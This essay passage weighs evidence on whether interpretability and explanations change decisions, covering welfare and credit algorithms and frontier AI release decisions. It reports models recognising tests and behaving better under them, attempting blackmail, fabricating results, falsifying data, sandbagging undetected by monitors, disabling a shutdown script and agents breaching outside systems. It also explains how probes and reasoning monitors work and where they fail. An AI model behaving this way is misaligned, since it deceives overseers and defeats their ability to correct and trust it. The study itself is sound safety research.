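The public rarely learns about models that developers repair or drop before release. Of the 61 public systems that Redden and colleagues found, governments had stopped only three during development and nine after a pilot, compared with 31 already in use. Early cancellations should be much more common, since a project is easiest to stop before it has users. The study probably found so few because journalists and campaigners seldom hear about a system that never started. Even after a public cancellation, the reason can be unclear. Johnson and colleagues found that owners had dropped most abandoned algorithms by choice, and that relatively few owners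 published their reasons.

The three rates also cannot include models that lenders never build because they would have to explain them. Deeks (2019) similarly argues that if judges demand explanations for algorithmic decisions, American agency heads will presumably insist on explainable systems in anticipation of lawsuits. An agency might choose a simpler benefits formula because of Idaho's experience without that choice appearing in any study.

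### The dispute over unseen effects

Critics of explanation rights think the visible record is poor because the rights don't do much. Edwards and Veale (2017), in *Slave to the Algorithm?*, point to finance and credit as industries where transparency rights haven't necessarily brought justice or effective remedies. They warn of "meaningless transparency", like the consent people give when they click through terms they haven't read. One of their reasons is that data protection law gives rights to individuals, while algorithms often do harm by how they classify groups. In *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018), they call the danger "an illusion of remedy".

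Critics in medicine make a similar argument. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) reports that Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues accept that explanation methods can be useful for studying a model's general behaviour, but not for judging a single case. A doctor often can't tell whether the explanation for one patient is sensible, so she falls back on intuition she has no good reason to trust. Other critics would rely on testing, and *To explain or not to explain?* reports the argument that clinicians care more about whether a system is accurate and validated than about how it reached its output. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, go further and argue that explainability doesn't currently meet the conditions that would justify requiring it by law.

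Defenders mostly see the value of explanations earlier, in how developers build a model, or later, in whether people can challenge its decisions, rather than claiming that individual explanations often expose faults. Cinà and colleagues argue that developers can use explanations to discard clinically implausible models before testing them on patients. Clinical trials are slow, expensive and often unsuccessful, so this could save a lot of time and money even if no doctor reads an explanation. They also think the objection about single cases applies mainly to images. A highlighted patch of pixels has no clear meaning, but a doctor who sees that a forecast depends on a patient's glucose level can compare it with the rest of the file.

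Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, would ask for a different kind of explanation. They observe that once people know how a model works, they usually judge whether it is acceptable by intuition. That is unsatisfying because machine learning is often meant to find patterns that defy intuition. To judge whether a rule is justified, people need to know why the developers chose the data, the target and the acceptable errors. The plan to discard implausible models also relies on intuition, as the doctors in Münster did when they removed curves.

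Their proposal fits the cases fairly well. The health-risk score's prediction target and Idaho's discarded records both concerned how people built the systems. Johnson and colleagues likewise say critics investigate either a system's outputs or its designers' decisions.

The law professor Margot Kaminski defends explanation rights as part of a larger system in which people can contest decisions and regulators can supervise companies. In her view, an explanation succeeds if it lets someone make a case, even if the model stays the same. An explanation that did only this would get grade 0 on the effect scale, which is a fair criticism of the scale. But contesting a decision can be expensive. Johnson and colleagues put the legal work for Idaho's Medicaid recipients at 2,000 hours, plus experts' fees, and few people who lose a benefit could pay for that.

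The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Edwards and Veale also want developers to assess risks before they build a system, and want regulators and campaign groups to have the power to review whole systems. Babic and colleagues consider the enthusiasm for explainability in healthcare "likely overstated", but HealthExec quotes them as preferring transparent models where fair procedure matters, even if those models are somewhat less accurate. The two sides still disagree about whether a duty to explain individual decisions makes developers more careful, or whether developers just add an explanation program at the end and change nothing else.

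### Data that could settle it

If explanation duties make developers more careful, models subject to a duty should have fewer indefensible inputs and fewer serious faults than similar models that aren't. If developers merely add an explanation at the end, there should be little difference between the two groups. When a duty takes effect on a fixed date in one country, a researcher could test this by comparing how models change there with how they change in a country where the law stays the same. She would need access to the models, because counting lawsuits or withdrawals would miss the faults that developers had avoided.

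A second study would need a complete list of systems to sample at random. Redden and colleagues recommend that every level of government keep a public register, and some supporters of registers want them to include audit results and the variables each system uses. A 2013 UK inventory, which Edwards and Veale mention, shows that governments can make such lists. It covered more than 500 models in national government and described how officials checked their quality. If researchers picked 100 systems at random from a list like that and followed them for five years, they would see routine cases as well as scandals.

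For each change, the organisation would have to record which check first revealed the fault, what else was known at the time and who made the decision. A supervisor could publish totals from banks' validation reports without naming any bank. The record should start when a developer first proposes a model, to include models that never reach validation.

Experiments can show whether explanations help readers catch more errors. *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, a journal editorial, recommends comparing people with and without explanations on the same AI predictions, and measuring how many errors they catch, how long they take and whether they accept good advice. Such a study wouldn't detect any effect on the developers, so a poor result would be evidence against showing explanations to doctors but not against requiring developers to produce them.

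### Choosing a reference class

Until such data exist, anyone who wants a starting estimate has to choose which past cases to use. In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky recommended that forecasters look at how similar efforts had turned out before considering the details of their own. Kahneman had learned this from a team that was writing a school curriculum. The work took eight years, though the team's members had expected to finish in about two until one of them recalled that around 40% of comparable teams had never finished and that the rest had taken at least seven years.

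Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned the advice into a procedure called *reference class forecasting*. The forecaster chooses a class of similar past projects, works out the distribution of their results, and places the new project in that distribution. British transport guidance from 2004 applied this to the cost of railways. Planners were to add 40% to their estimate for a 50% chance of staying within budget, and 57% for an 80% chance.

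Flyvbjerg advises choosing a class broad enough to give meaningful statistics but narrow enough to be comparable with the new project. It is difficult to do both with 24 systems. The three hospital research models are the closest match for a skilled team that inspects its own model before release, and two of them led to a changed decision. With a uniform prior, this gives a mean of 60% and a 95% interval from 19% to 93%, which is too wide to be much use. For the 12 inspected systems that organisations were already using or trying out, the rate is zero on a strict count and 50% on a generous one. For notices to refused borrowers, there is no documented success and no count of attempts.

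The railway planners' reference class also includes ordinary results, because a railway that stays within budget is as visible as one that goes over. A class of algorithms built from court cases and newspaper investigations leaves out ordinary results, and narrowing the class won't add them.

For a close inspection by competent people, the best starting estimate is probably 13%, the strict rate across all 15 inspected systems, though anything from 3% to 43% is plausible. A team's ability to edit its own model before release is a reason to go higher within that range. For an explanation sent to a member of the public, the estimate should be close to zero, at least for changes to the model itself.

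## Interpretability evidence in frontier model release decisions

Some developers of frontier models examine a new model's internal workings before releasing it and publish some of their findings in a *system card*, a long report that accompanies the model. The effect scale applies here with little change. Grade 1 is a revised test or a new caveat in the system card. Grade 2 is retraining the model, adding a safeguard, limiting who may use it or delaying its release. Grade 3 is cancelling or reversing the release.

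Developers report on themselves in these cases. They choose which findings to publish and decide how serious each one is, and outsiders rarely have the access to check. Most of the cases come from Anthropic. Amodei wrote that the company would try to apply interpretability commercially, so it has a reason to publicise useful results. A company planning a launch also has a reason to conclude that nothing it found is serious.

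### Four ways to examine a model's internal activity

A language model turns each piece of text into long lists of numbers, called *activations*, and repeatedly transforms them before it produces the next word. A *probe* is a simple classifier that takes activations as input. Researchers collect activations from texts that do and don't contain, say, a request for help with hacking, and fit a weight to each number, much as a lender sets the points on a scorecard. If **h** is the list of activations and **w** the list of weights, the probe calculates **w** · **h** + *b* and flags the text when the result passes a threshold. This takes little extra computation, because the model has already calculated **h**. But the probe is only trained to detect what its builders had in mind, and it may learn a shortcut, such as flagging technical vocabulary.

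Researchers use *learned features* to look for concepts that nobody specified in advance. They train a second network, a *sparse autoencoder*, to rebuild each list of activations as a sum of a few patterns from a very large set. People or another AI model then read the texts that activate a pattern most strongly and label the pattern. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, although Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. The labels for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, included "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion", according to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of Anthropic's methods.

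With *steering*, researchers change a model's activations while it is running. They can get a direction **v** by taking the difference between the activations from a prompt that looks like a test and those from one that looks like ordinary use. They then replace the activations **h** with **h** − *α***v**, where *α* sets the strength of the change, and observe what the model does. This shows whether the direction affects behaviour, which a probe can't show. However, the change may also disturb something else in the model, so the new behaviour could be a side effect.

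Researchers can also turn activations into sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses two copies of the model. One writes a description of the activations, and the other tries to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for close reconstruction but doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so the method assumes that activations are hard to reconstruct from an inaccurate description. The researchers found that descriptions became more informative over training, and they checked their main examples by other means. A wrong description could still sound convincing, and fluent sentences may persuade readers more easily than a heat map does.

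### What Anthropic found before its releases

The clearest success concerns Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. On Anthropic's existing tests, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour its developers didn't intend, had dropped to 0%, but the model had also become good at recognising tests. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a direction associated with that recognition, the rate rose to about 8%, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Google DeepMind's team, which wrote that account, thinks the usual remedy of better test data would have been very difficult, because the scenarios would have to pass for ordinary use. So the internal method probably made a difference that other evidence wouldn't have. But the change was in the test result, which is grade 1, and Anthropic released the model.

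A later experiment with Anthropic's Jacobian lens, which links a model's internal patterns to single words, supports the finding. Researchers applied the lens to Sonnet 4.5 during a staged test of whether the model would blackmail a supervisor, and it detected the words "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything. When they disabled the patterns linked to those words, the model attempted blackmail in some runs, according to The Decoder's *Claude's hidden inner monologue is now readable*.

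Steering gave a less clear result on Claude Opus 4.6. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic as finding "modest increases in certain forms of misaligned behavior", mainly cooperation with harmful instructions. Anthropic considered that the model might be more willing to help with real misuse than the tests suggested, or that it might recognise misuse partly by suspecting a test, in which case it would be just as suspicious of real requests. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that the natural language autoencoders also indicated unspoken recognition of tests in more than 5% of cases on 10 of 16 evaluations, though on most of them the model hardly ever mentioned it.

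Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say the autoencoders helped diagnose safety-relevant behaviour in Opus 4.6 as well. Engineers may have corrected the training as a result, which would be grade 2, but the documented effect on the release is a set of caveats.

Anthropic reported similar findings on its next models:

- For Claude Mythos Preview, an automated system used learned features to search samples of training transcripts for signs of deception and other problems, according to *Section 4b*, a summary of the system card.
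- Suppressing test recognition in Claude Opus 4.7 increased deceptive behaviour more than it had in earlier models, according to allthings.how.
- Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless actions to complete a user's task, and Anthropic reported internal evidence that the model represented them as transgressive at the time.
- The internal activity of Claude Sonnet 5 largely distinguished tests from real use. Anthropic described the effect on behaviour as modest so far but worth watching.

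Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 shows the procedure most clearly. An AI investigator compared transcripts with written descriptions of the model's activations and looked for discrepancies. In one transcript, the model had rewritten the computer opponent in a browser game and claimed that the new version "wins decisively" in its runs, although it could not run code. The description of the activations at that point called the passage an invented account of an experiment. In another transcript, the model gave sensible support over many simulated months to a user who had become dependent on it. The descriptions presented the conversation as a graded exercise, although nobody had mentioned grading.

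Anthropic judged that none of these findings indicated a significant misalignment concern and released the model, so this case is grade 0. The investigator mostly read transcripts that behavioural monitoring had already flagged, so it had little chance of finding a fault in a conversation that looked harmless. A careful reader could also have caught the invented game results without examining the model's internals, by noticing that the session had no tool for running code. The activations came from an earlier version of the model than the one Anthropic released.

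Other evidence did change the training of later models. While reviewing training data, Anthropic found that some computer-use exercises accidentally rewarded the model for guessing login details. It audited every exercise in that set and removed the faulty ones from future training runs, a grade 2 change. It also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic misalignment from very low to low, citing recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations that outside evaluators had caught and Anthropic had missed in its own assessments. It kept the rating at low for Claude Opus 5.5 later in September.

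In November, Claude Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion of being tested more often than any recent Claude model except Fable 5.2, which runs on the same underlying model. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic used interpretability, training monitoring, transcript reviews and external tests, and rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low. Because several kinds of evidence supported that rating, an outsider can't tell whether interpretability affected it.

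Internal evidence has been published for nine models, including Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic examined with the same procedure as Mythos 5.1. No public record appears to show that this evidence changed whether, when or to whom Anthropic released any of them. At the 13% success rate estimated earlier for close inspections, nine inspections would produce no decision change 0.87⁹, or about 29%, of the time, so the result is compatible with that estimate and with any other rate up to about 28%. It is weaker evidence than nine independent cases would be, because one company inspected successive versions of similar models.

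### Probes that run inside products

Anthropic also uses probes as a safeguard against *prompt injection*, an attack that hides instructions in a web page or file for the model to follow. Anthropic says they inspect the results of a tool, such as a web search, before the model acts on them. The probes are always on in Claude Cowork, one of its products for office work. Anthropic's description would also fit a filter that reads only the text, so the probes count as interpretability only if Anthropic is using "probe" in its usual sense.

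The table shows how often a strong automated attacker succeeded in coding tasks. The attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios, and each model could reason at length before acting.

| Model | Successful attempts without probes | With probes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.9% | 12.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.9% | 34.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.9% | 18.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.5% | 15.8% |

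The probes cut successful attempts by almost four-fifths on Fable 5.1 and by only about a fifth on Sonnet 5. The Fable 5.1 figure should be read with care because a separate safety filter sent about 64% of its requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, and every successful attack without probes came through that older model. With the probes on, the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios. In tests where the model operated a computer through its screen, the probes made no difference to Fable 5.1, but hardly any attacks had worked without them.

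The probe is grade 2 by its effect because it blocks some of the product's actions, but it doesn't fit the six steps from explanation to repair because nobody reads an explanation or recognises a fault in the model. I would therefore leave it out of the success rate. It is still the best evidence that access to a model's internals can change a product in everyday use, and a company can check its value by turning it off and counting attacks.

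### What drove the large decisions of 2026

Companies restricted or delayed several frontier models in 2026, and the reported reasons came from what the models did or could do.

| Decision | Reported evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to cybersecurity firms | The model could find exploitable flaws in widely used software | 2 |
| OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks | Its agents had attacked another company's systems | 2 |
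| OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra | The model's hacking abilities might reach a critical level | 2 |
| OpenAI paused training again in September | An agent had got round restrictions on internet access | 2 |
| OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | The model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests | 2 or 3 |

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, attributes Anthropic's restriction to the damage attackers could do with the model's discoveries. OpenAI's first pause came after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation in July. OpenAI used the time to improve isolation, monitoring and alignment training, and held back its largest run until 28 August. It also slowed Astra's release to add safety tests, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Axios' earlier *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights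 AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested the delay might be the first public case of a developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns.

Press accounts differ on the cause of the September pause. The Press Trust of India traced it to an agent that had bypassed an internet filter during training, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra that month. That decision is grade 3 if OpenAI has abandoned the model and grade 2 if the company releases it later.

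The Hugging Face investigation did use an explanation of sorts, the reasoning that language models often write out before they act. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that one agent had written "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". This helped investigators understand an attack that had already been discovered. The model produced this text, so it is part of the model's behaviour and not a reading of its activations.

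OpenAI relied on similar evidence when it released Astra. Its *Safety overview* (2026) cites behavioural tests, attempts to break the model's safeguards, and a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor. The overview mentions no method that reads activations, though OpenAI may have used some and left them out of the summary. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its written reasoning, and concluded that auditing needs methods beyond reading that reasoning. Transformer raised the concern that Astra recognises tests and might be behaving well in order to pass them, a problem that steering had exposed in Sonnet 4.5.

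These release decisions are a somewhat unfair test of interpretability. If a company wants to know whether a model can break into a protected system, asking it to try is more direct than studying its activations. Interpretability methods are more likely to affect a decision when the company wants to know why a model behaved well.

### Amodei's urgency and DeepMind's change of course

Amodei argued in 2025 that interpretability was in a race with the models. He thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, and considered it basically unacceptable to deploy such systems without knowing how they work. Deception was one of his major concerns, because watching what a model does can't reliably reveal that it is deceiving people. His long-term aim was a scan that would very likely find a wide range of faults, including tendencies to deceive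 or seek power and weaknesses that let users get around safeguards.

He said he would bet strongly on reaching that point within five to ten years, but that this might be too late. Anthropic therefore aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. As an early sign of progress, he cited an exercise in which one team planted a fault in a model and several others found it, some with the help of interpretability tools. He opposed a legal duty to perform scans because it wasn't yet clear what the law should require, but he wanted companies to disclose how they use interpretability in testing.

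Google DeepMind's team gives different reasons for what it calls *pragmatic interpretability*. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says the team was disappointed by its own and others' progress towards reverse-engineering whole networks, and that most existing techniques struggle with large models that act over many steps. The team also regrets that for much of 2024 it judged sparse autoencoders by how closely they rebuilt activations, without knowing how close was close enough to be useful. It had predicted that classifiers built on learned features would handle unfamiliar data better than other classifiers, but they mostly didn't. The features were still good at revealing things nobody was looking for.

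The team now starts from a task with a measurable result and tries the simplest method first. It wants research to pay off within about ten years and gives extra weight to the possibility that human-level AI is two to five years away. It still regards full reverse-engineering as "one bet among several" that others should continue. It doesn't see Rudin's alternative of transparent models as practical for frontier systems, because it sees no sign that they will become cheap enough.

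The two positions differ mainly on how much understanding is enough. DeepMind's team points out that the best steering direction for Sonnet 4.5 came from a single pair of prompts, and that learned features did no better despite years of investment. The system cards so far fit DeepMind's view better than Amodei's, because they describe partial findings about particular behaviours and nothing close to a general scan. Better methods could change that, and a working general scan would be far more useful than a steering direction.

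Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved towards practical work too. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that the team now favours research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its priorities include monitoring for misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words, and tracing the causes of incidents such as cyberattacks by Claude on real systems. Such an investigation begins after somebody has noticed the incident, so it can't raise the discovery rate for interpretability, but it could raise the credit rate if Anthropic changes how it trains Claude because of the findings.

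## How frontier models differ and which way each difference moves the estimate

The earlier estimate of 13% for close inspections comes from hospital forecasts, welfare formulas, credit scores and similar systems. Frontier language models differ from these systems in ways that could make the rate for interpretability several times higher or lower.

### The developer can change the model

The Austrian woman who was refused a phone contract spent years asking for a formula she had no power to change. At a frontier AI company, the researchers who study a new model have its weights, and their colleagues can retrain it. They also see data that outsiders don't. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* partly credits the success of Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic to its early access to new models and to private records of their training. Outsiders can't read a closed model's activations, as Li,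 Ochwang'i and colleagues point out in *EvalDetectBench* (2026).

Frontier AI developers can edit or reject their own models, which should raise the rate at which explanations change decisions. The two clear successes in the record, the 1990s pneumonia project and the Münster model, came from teams with the same freedom. But JPMorgan's reviewers approved a flawed trading model even though their own company could have fixed it. An interpretability researcher whose managers can overrule her is in much the same position.

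Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) argues that outside evaluators should also have access to models' internals. That would add readers who don't profit from the launch, though they would still depend on the developer to act.

### Researchers can test a finding by intervening

A researcher can use steering to check what a pattern of activations does, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A manager would find the result harder to dismiss than a heat map, so this difference also raises the estimate.

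Interventions can mislead too. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that several of the steering directions Anthropic's team tried on Sonnet 4.5 stopped it from mentioning tests but did not make it attempt blackmail. Someone who tried only one of those could have concluded that recognising tests made no difference to the model's behaviour.

In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) steered several open-weight models. Pushing the activations towards a direction linked to being tested made the models say more often that they were being tested, raising the average score by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. Pushing the other way didn't reliably lower the score, because the models hardly ever mentioned tests without steering. Strong pushes broke some models, and one returned empty answers.

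### Behavioural tests miss rare failures

Outcome testing exposed many faults in deployed systems because missed sepsis cases and false fraud findings were common enough to count. A language model's worst failures may be much rarer. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave GPT-6 Astra the same simulated research task 10,000 times before its release. Astra falsified data in 17 of those runs, or 0.17%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). With only 100 runs, Apollo would have had about an 84% chance (0.9983¹⁰⁰) of seeing no falsification. At that rate, a tester needs about 1,760 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. The tester also has to think of the right task, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that some problems may appear only in real use.

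The same task would have exposed Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, almost immediately, because Sol falsified data in 36 of 100 runs. As models improve, their remaining failures become harder to find by testing, so a method that could directly detect a tendency to falsify data would become more valuable.

### Models recognise tests

A bank's tree-based model gives the same forecast whether a validator or a loan officer runs it, but a language model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. Researchers call the ability to tell a test from real use *evaluation awareness*.

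In 2025, Apollo and OpenAI studied whether models recognise that they are being tested. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo described a sharp rise in this awareness that year in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), which puts it at 1% to 2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 20.6% for some experimental models. The experimental models had gone through extra reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. Some models searched for the files that would grade them. Covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers suppressed the awareness and decreased when they induced it. The percentages depend heavily on the test, though. Li and colleagues cite another Apollo result in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being tested in up to a third of runs.

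Models can learn to reason about how they are being evaluated without being trained to do so. OpenAI found that o3 and its later models reasoned more about grading and oversight as training to improve their capabilities continued. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) adds that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

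Li and colleagues measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use when asked directly. They collected 413 records of tests and 333 of real conversations and coding sessions. Each model read a record and answered up to five questions, such as whether the user seemed to have a real problem to solve. The models' AUC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would score 0.5. Within the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model tested did best. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest overall, and it has since had several successors.

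These scores probably overstate what a model would notice unprompted. They also depend partly on which model produced the real conversations, because every model that judged them rated Claude Opus 4.5's the most natural. On the other hand, the researchers couldn't check whether the models answered honestly.

Counting how often a model mentions being tested gives a lower bound instead. Apollo found that Astra did so in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5, and in 50.6% at the highest setting. Apollo therefore didn't regard Astra's low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about its alignment. Apollo also had only three days for the work. Heidari and colleagues describe another case, in which an outside evaluator declined to give any verdict on a frontier model because the model mentioned being tested so often.

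Rates of stated test awareness haven't risen with every model. Forkast reports that Apollo found it in 43% of samples from a version of GPT-5.5 and 16% from GPT-5.6 Sol, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that Apollo couldn't see Sol's written reasoning. If the rate did fall, the model could be recognising fewer tests or mentioning them less. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 didn't always state its awareness.

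Frontier models may be able to tell when they are being tested. This difference probably raises the rate most, because a developer that can't trust good behaviour in a test has more reason to examine the model's internals. But the internal evidence needs checking too. Heidari and colleagues built probes that distinguished tests from real use in all six models they studied, with an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer. They then compared each probe's score on a prompt with whether the model said it was being tested. The correlation never exceeded 0.19 and was mostly no better than for a random direction. The probes may have detected awareness that the models didn't mention, or just the style of test questions.

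### Written reasoning reveals less than it did

Investigators can also read the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. Google DeepMind's team did this when Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The reasoning suggested that the model was confused by conflicting instructions to finish its maths problems and to allow the shutdown. The team did not need to examine the model's activations to fix this. It changed the prompt to give the shutdown priority, and the model then always complied.

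Monitoring a model by reading its reasoning may not keep working. Gizmodo notes that OpenAI researchers and others called such monitoring valuable but "fragile" in a 2025 paper. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning was less *monitorable* than GPT-5.6 Sol's, meaning that a reader was less able to tell from it what the model was doing. In OpenAI's tests, a second model read Astra's reasoning, its actions or both, and answered a question about its behaviour. Astra's reasoning was less informative at most lengths, mainly because it was shorter and often left out the evidence the reader needed. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on purpose, Astra could do so undetected.

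Astra's actions had become somewhat easier to interpret, but the reason was not always reassuring. In one test, both models leaked the same confidential figures, and a monitor caught Astra more often because Astra hid them less skilfully. OpenAI stresses that the most worrying results come from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that it found no sign of secret messages in the reasoning.

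OpenAI released Astra anyway, citing tests in which it respected restrictions more often than Sol did. But in its simulated coding tasks, OpenAI identified misbehaviour from the models' written reasoning, so Astra may have been flagged less often partly because its reasoning revealed less.

This lowers the chance that someone relying on written reasoning will find a fault. It could make methods that read activations more valuable, and OpenAI lists such methods among the alternatives it is investigating. But researchers who study activations often get their first ideas from what a model writes, so the net effect on interpretability is probably a small reduction for now.

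### No legal duty, and rivals close behind

No law appears to require a developer to explain how a frontier model works before releasing it, and SR 26-2, the American guidance on bank models, excludes generative AI. In Idaho a judge could order the state to hand over its formula and then rule on what it contained, but a researcher at an AI company who finds something alarming has no comparable authority to rely on. This lowers the estimated rate, though perhaps not by much, since the doctors in Münster edited their model without a legal duty to do so.

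Commercial pressure is likely to matter more. JPMorgan's reviewers hurried because one office wanted its model approved, and an AI company may lose customers to a rival for every month it delays. The direct evidence is mostly expert opinion. Fortune (2026) reported that safety researchers were alarmed by OpenAI's use in Astra of *looped Transformers*, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly. They worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the design and taking it further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, warned that "even if OpenAI doesn't go further", others might. OpenAI is quite confident that the design did not cause Astra's greater control over its written reasoning.

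Companies delayed or restricted several models in 2026 despite commercial pressure, but they did so after alarming behaviour or clear evidence of dangerous abilities. They can much more easily disregard a pattern in a model's activations that researchers interpret in two different ways.

### Size and speed

Two physicians and a developer could discuss all 80 curves of the Münster model. Nobody can read a frontier model that way, and by the time researchers understand one version, the company may be selling the next. Even simple methods don't always transfer between models. Li and colleagues found that a fixed set of questions chosen for one model could understate another's ability to recognise tests by up to 0.08 AUC. In Heidari and colleagues' study, the probe worked best at different layers in different models.

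Some evidence suggests that work on one version of a model can carry over to the next. Heidari and colleagues compared the direction associated with tests at successive stages of training in two open models. After the first round of fine-tuning, the direction barely changed, with a similarity of at least 0.998 between later stages, where 1 means identical. A developer that updates an existing model may therefore be able to reuse a probe. This finding doesn't cover new models trained from scratch, so size and speed still lower the rate overall.

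### No agreed finding that stops a release

Under OpenAI's written rule for dangerous hacking ability, a model reaches the Critical level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI can test a model against these conditions and apply stricter safeguards if the model meets either one.

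Internal findings have no agreed equivalent. OpenAI says it won't accept further loss of monitorability "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model is well aligned, but its statement gives no figure. Kokotajlo has urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard. A company could set its own limit, for example by refusing to release a model if its rate of misaligned behaviour rises above 5% when researchers suppress its recognition of tests. Sonnet 4.5, at about 8%, would have failed. Without such a limit, researchers have to argue each case from the beginning with people who want to launch the model, which makes findings less likely to change decisions.

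### Tendencies instead of single decisions

A lender explains one refusal or a fixed scoring rule. Researchers studying frontier models are often looking for a *disposition*, a tendency to behave a certain way in certain circumstances. In simulated hacking challenges run by the UK AI Security Institute, Astra attacked targets outside its task in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they explicitly ruled it out. Astra often suspected that the challenges were simulations, and the institute doesn't yet know whether it would have attacked real targets.

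Interpretability might help here, because activations could show whether the model treated the targets as fake. But a developer may never see the circumstances that would confirm or refute a claim about a model's disposition, whereas a bank can eventually check a forecast against who defaulted. It is hard to tell whether this difference raises or lowers the rate.

Release decisions are also so rare that one case can change the estimate substantially. Anthropic published internal evidence on nine models without any documented effect on a release. With a uniform prior, that record gives an expected rate of 1 in 11, or about 9%. If the evidence led the company to delay the tenth model, the expected rate would rise to 2 in 12, or about 17%.

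### Combining the differences

A forecaster can express each difference as a factor and multiply the odds by it. For example, a starting rate of 10% means one success for every nine failures, or odds of 1 to 9. If the differences together multiply those odds by 3, the result is 3 to 9, a rate of 25%. If they multiply the odds by one third, the result is 1 to 27, a rate of about 3.6%.

The table shows how two reasonable people could reach those results. The factors are invented, and both people leave out the differences whose direction is unclear.

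| Difference | Hopeful forecaster | Doubtful forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Developer can change the model | 2 | 1 |
| Researchers can test findings by intervening | 1.5 | 1 |
| Behavioural tests are weaker | 2 | 2 |
| Written reasoning reveals less | 1 | 3/4 |
| No law requires an explanation | 1 | 3/4 |
| Commercial pressure | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| Size and speed | 1 | 2/3 |
| No agreed standard | 2/3 | 2/3 |
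| Combined factor | 3 | 1/3 |
| Adjusted rate | 25% | 3.6% |

These factors are judgements, and no data set supplies them. Small errors also compound, so if each of the eight factors is 15% too high, their product is about three times too high.

Multiplying the factors can also count the same thing twice. The 13% already includes some of the benefit of the developer's position, so the doubtful forecaster uses a factor of 1 for that difference. Commercial pressure and the lack of a standard overlap because a company racing its competitors has less reason to agree to rules that could stop it.

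### Whether the past cases are comparable at all

Adjusting the odds makes sense only if the past cases are roughly the right starting point, and there is a good argument that they aren't. In most of the public cases, somebody could see the harm without an explanation, so it is not surprising that explanations were seldom the first sign of it. Frontier interpretability is meant for the opposite situation, in which a model behaves well because it recognises the test and shows its fault only later. How often explanations changed welfare formulas may have no bearing on that. If interpretability becomes the "MRI for AI" that Amodei hopes for, using this record would be like predicting how often a scan changes a surgeon's plan from how often patients' letters do, and no set of factors could correct for the mismatch.

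Most of the six steps from an explanation to a repair depend on people. A better scan of the model would improve the first two steps, producing an explanation and making it faithful to the model, and might make a fault easier to recognise. Somebody would still have to read the result, have the authority to act and accept the downsides of changing the model. An AI company with a launch date could ignore a known fault, as the Australian government did with Robodebt. Forecasters who reject the whole record need another basis for their estimates, and the obvious one is what researchers expect of their own project. Such expectations can be very unreliable, as Kahneman's example of a curriculum team shows.

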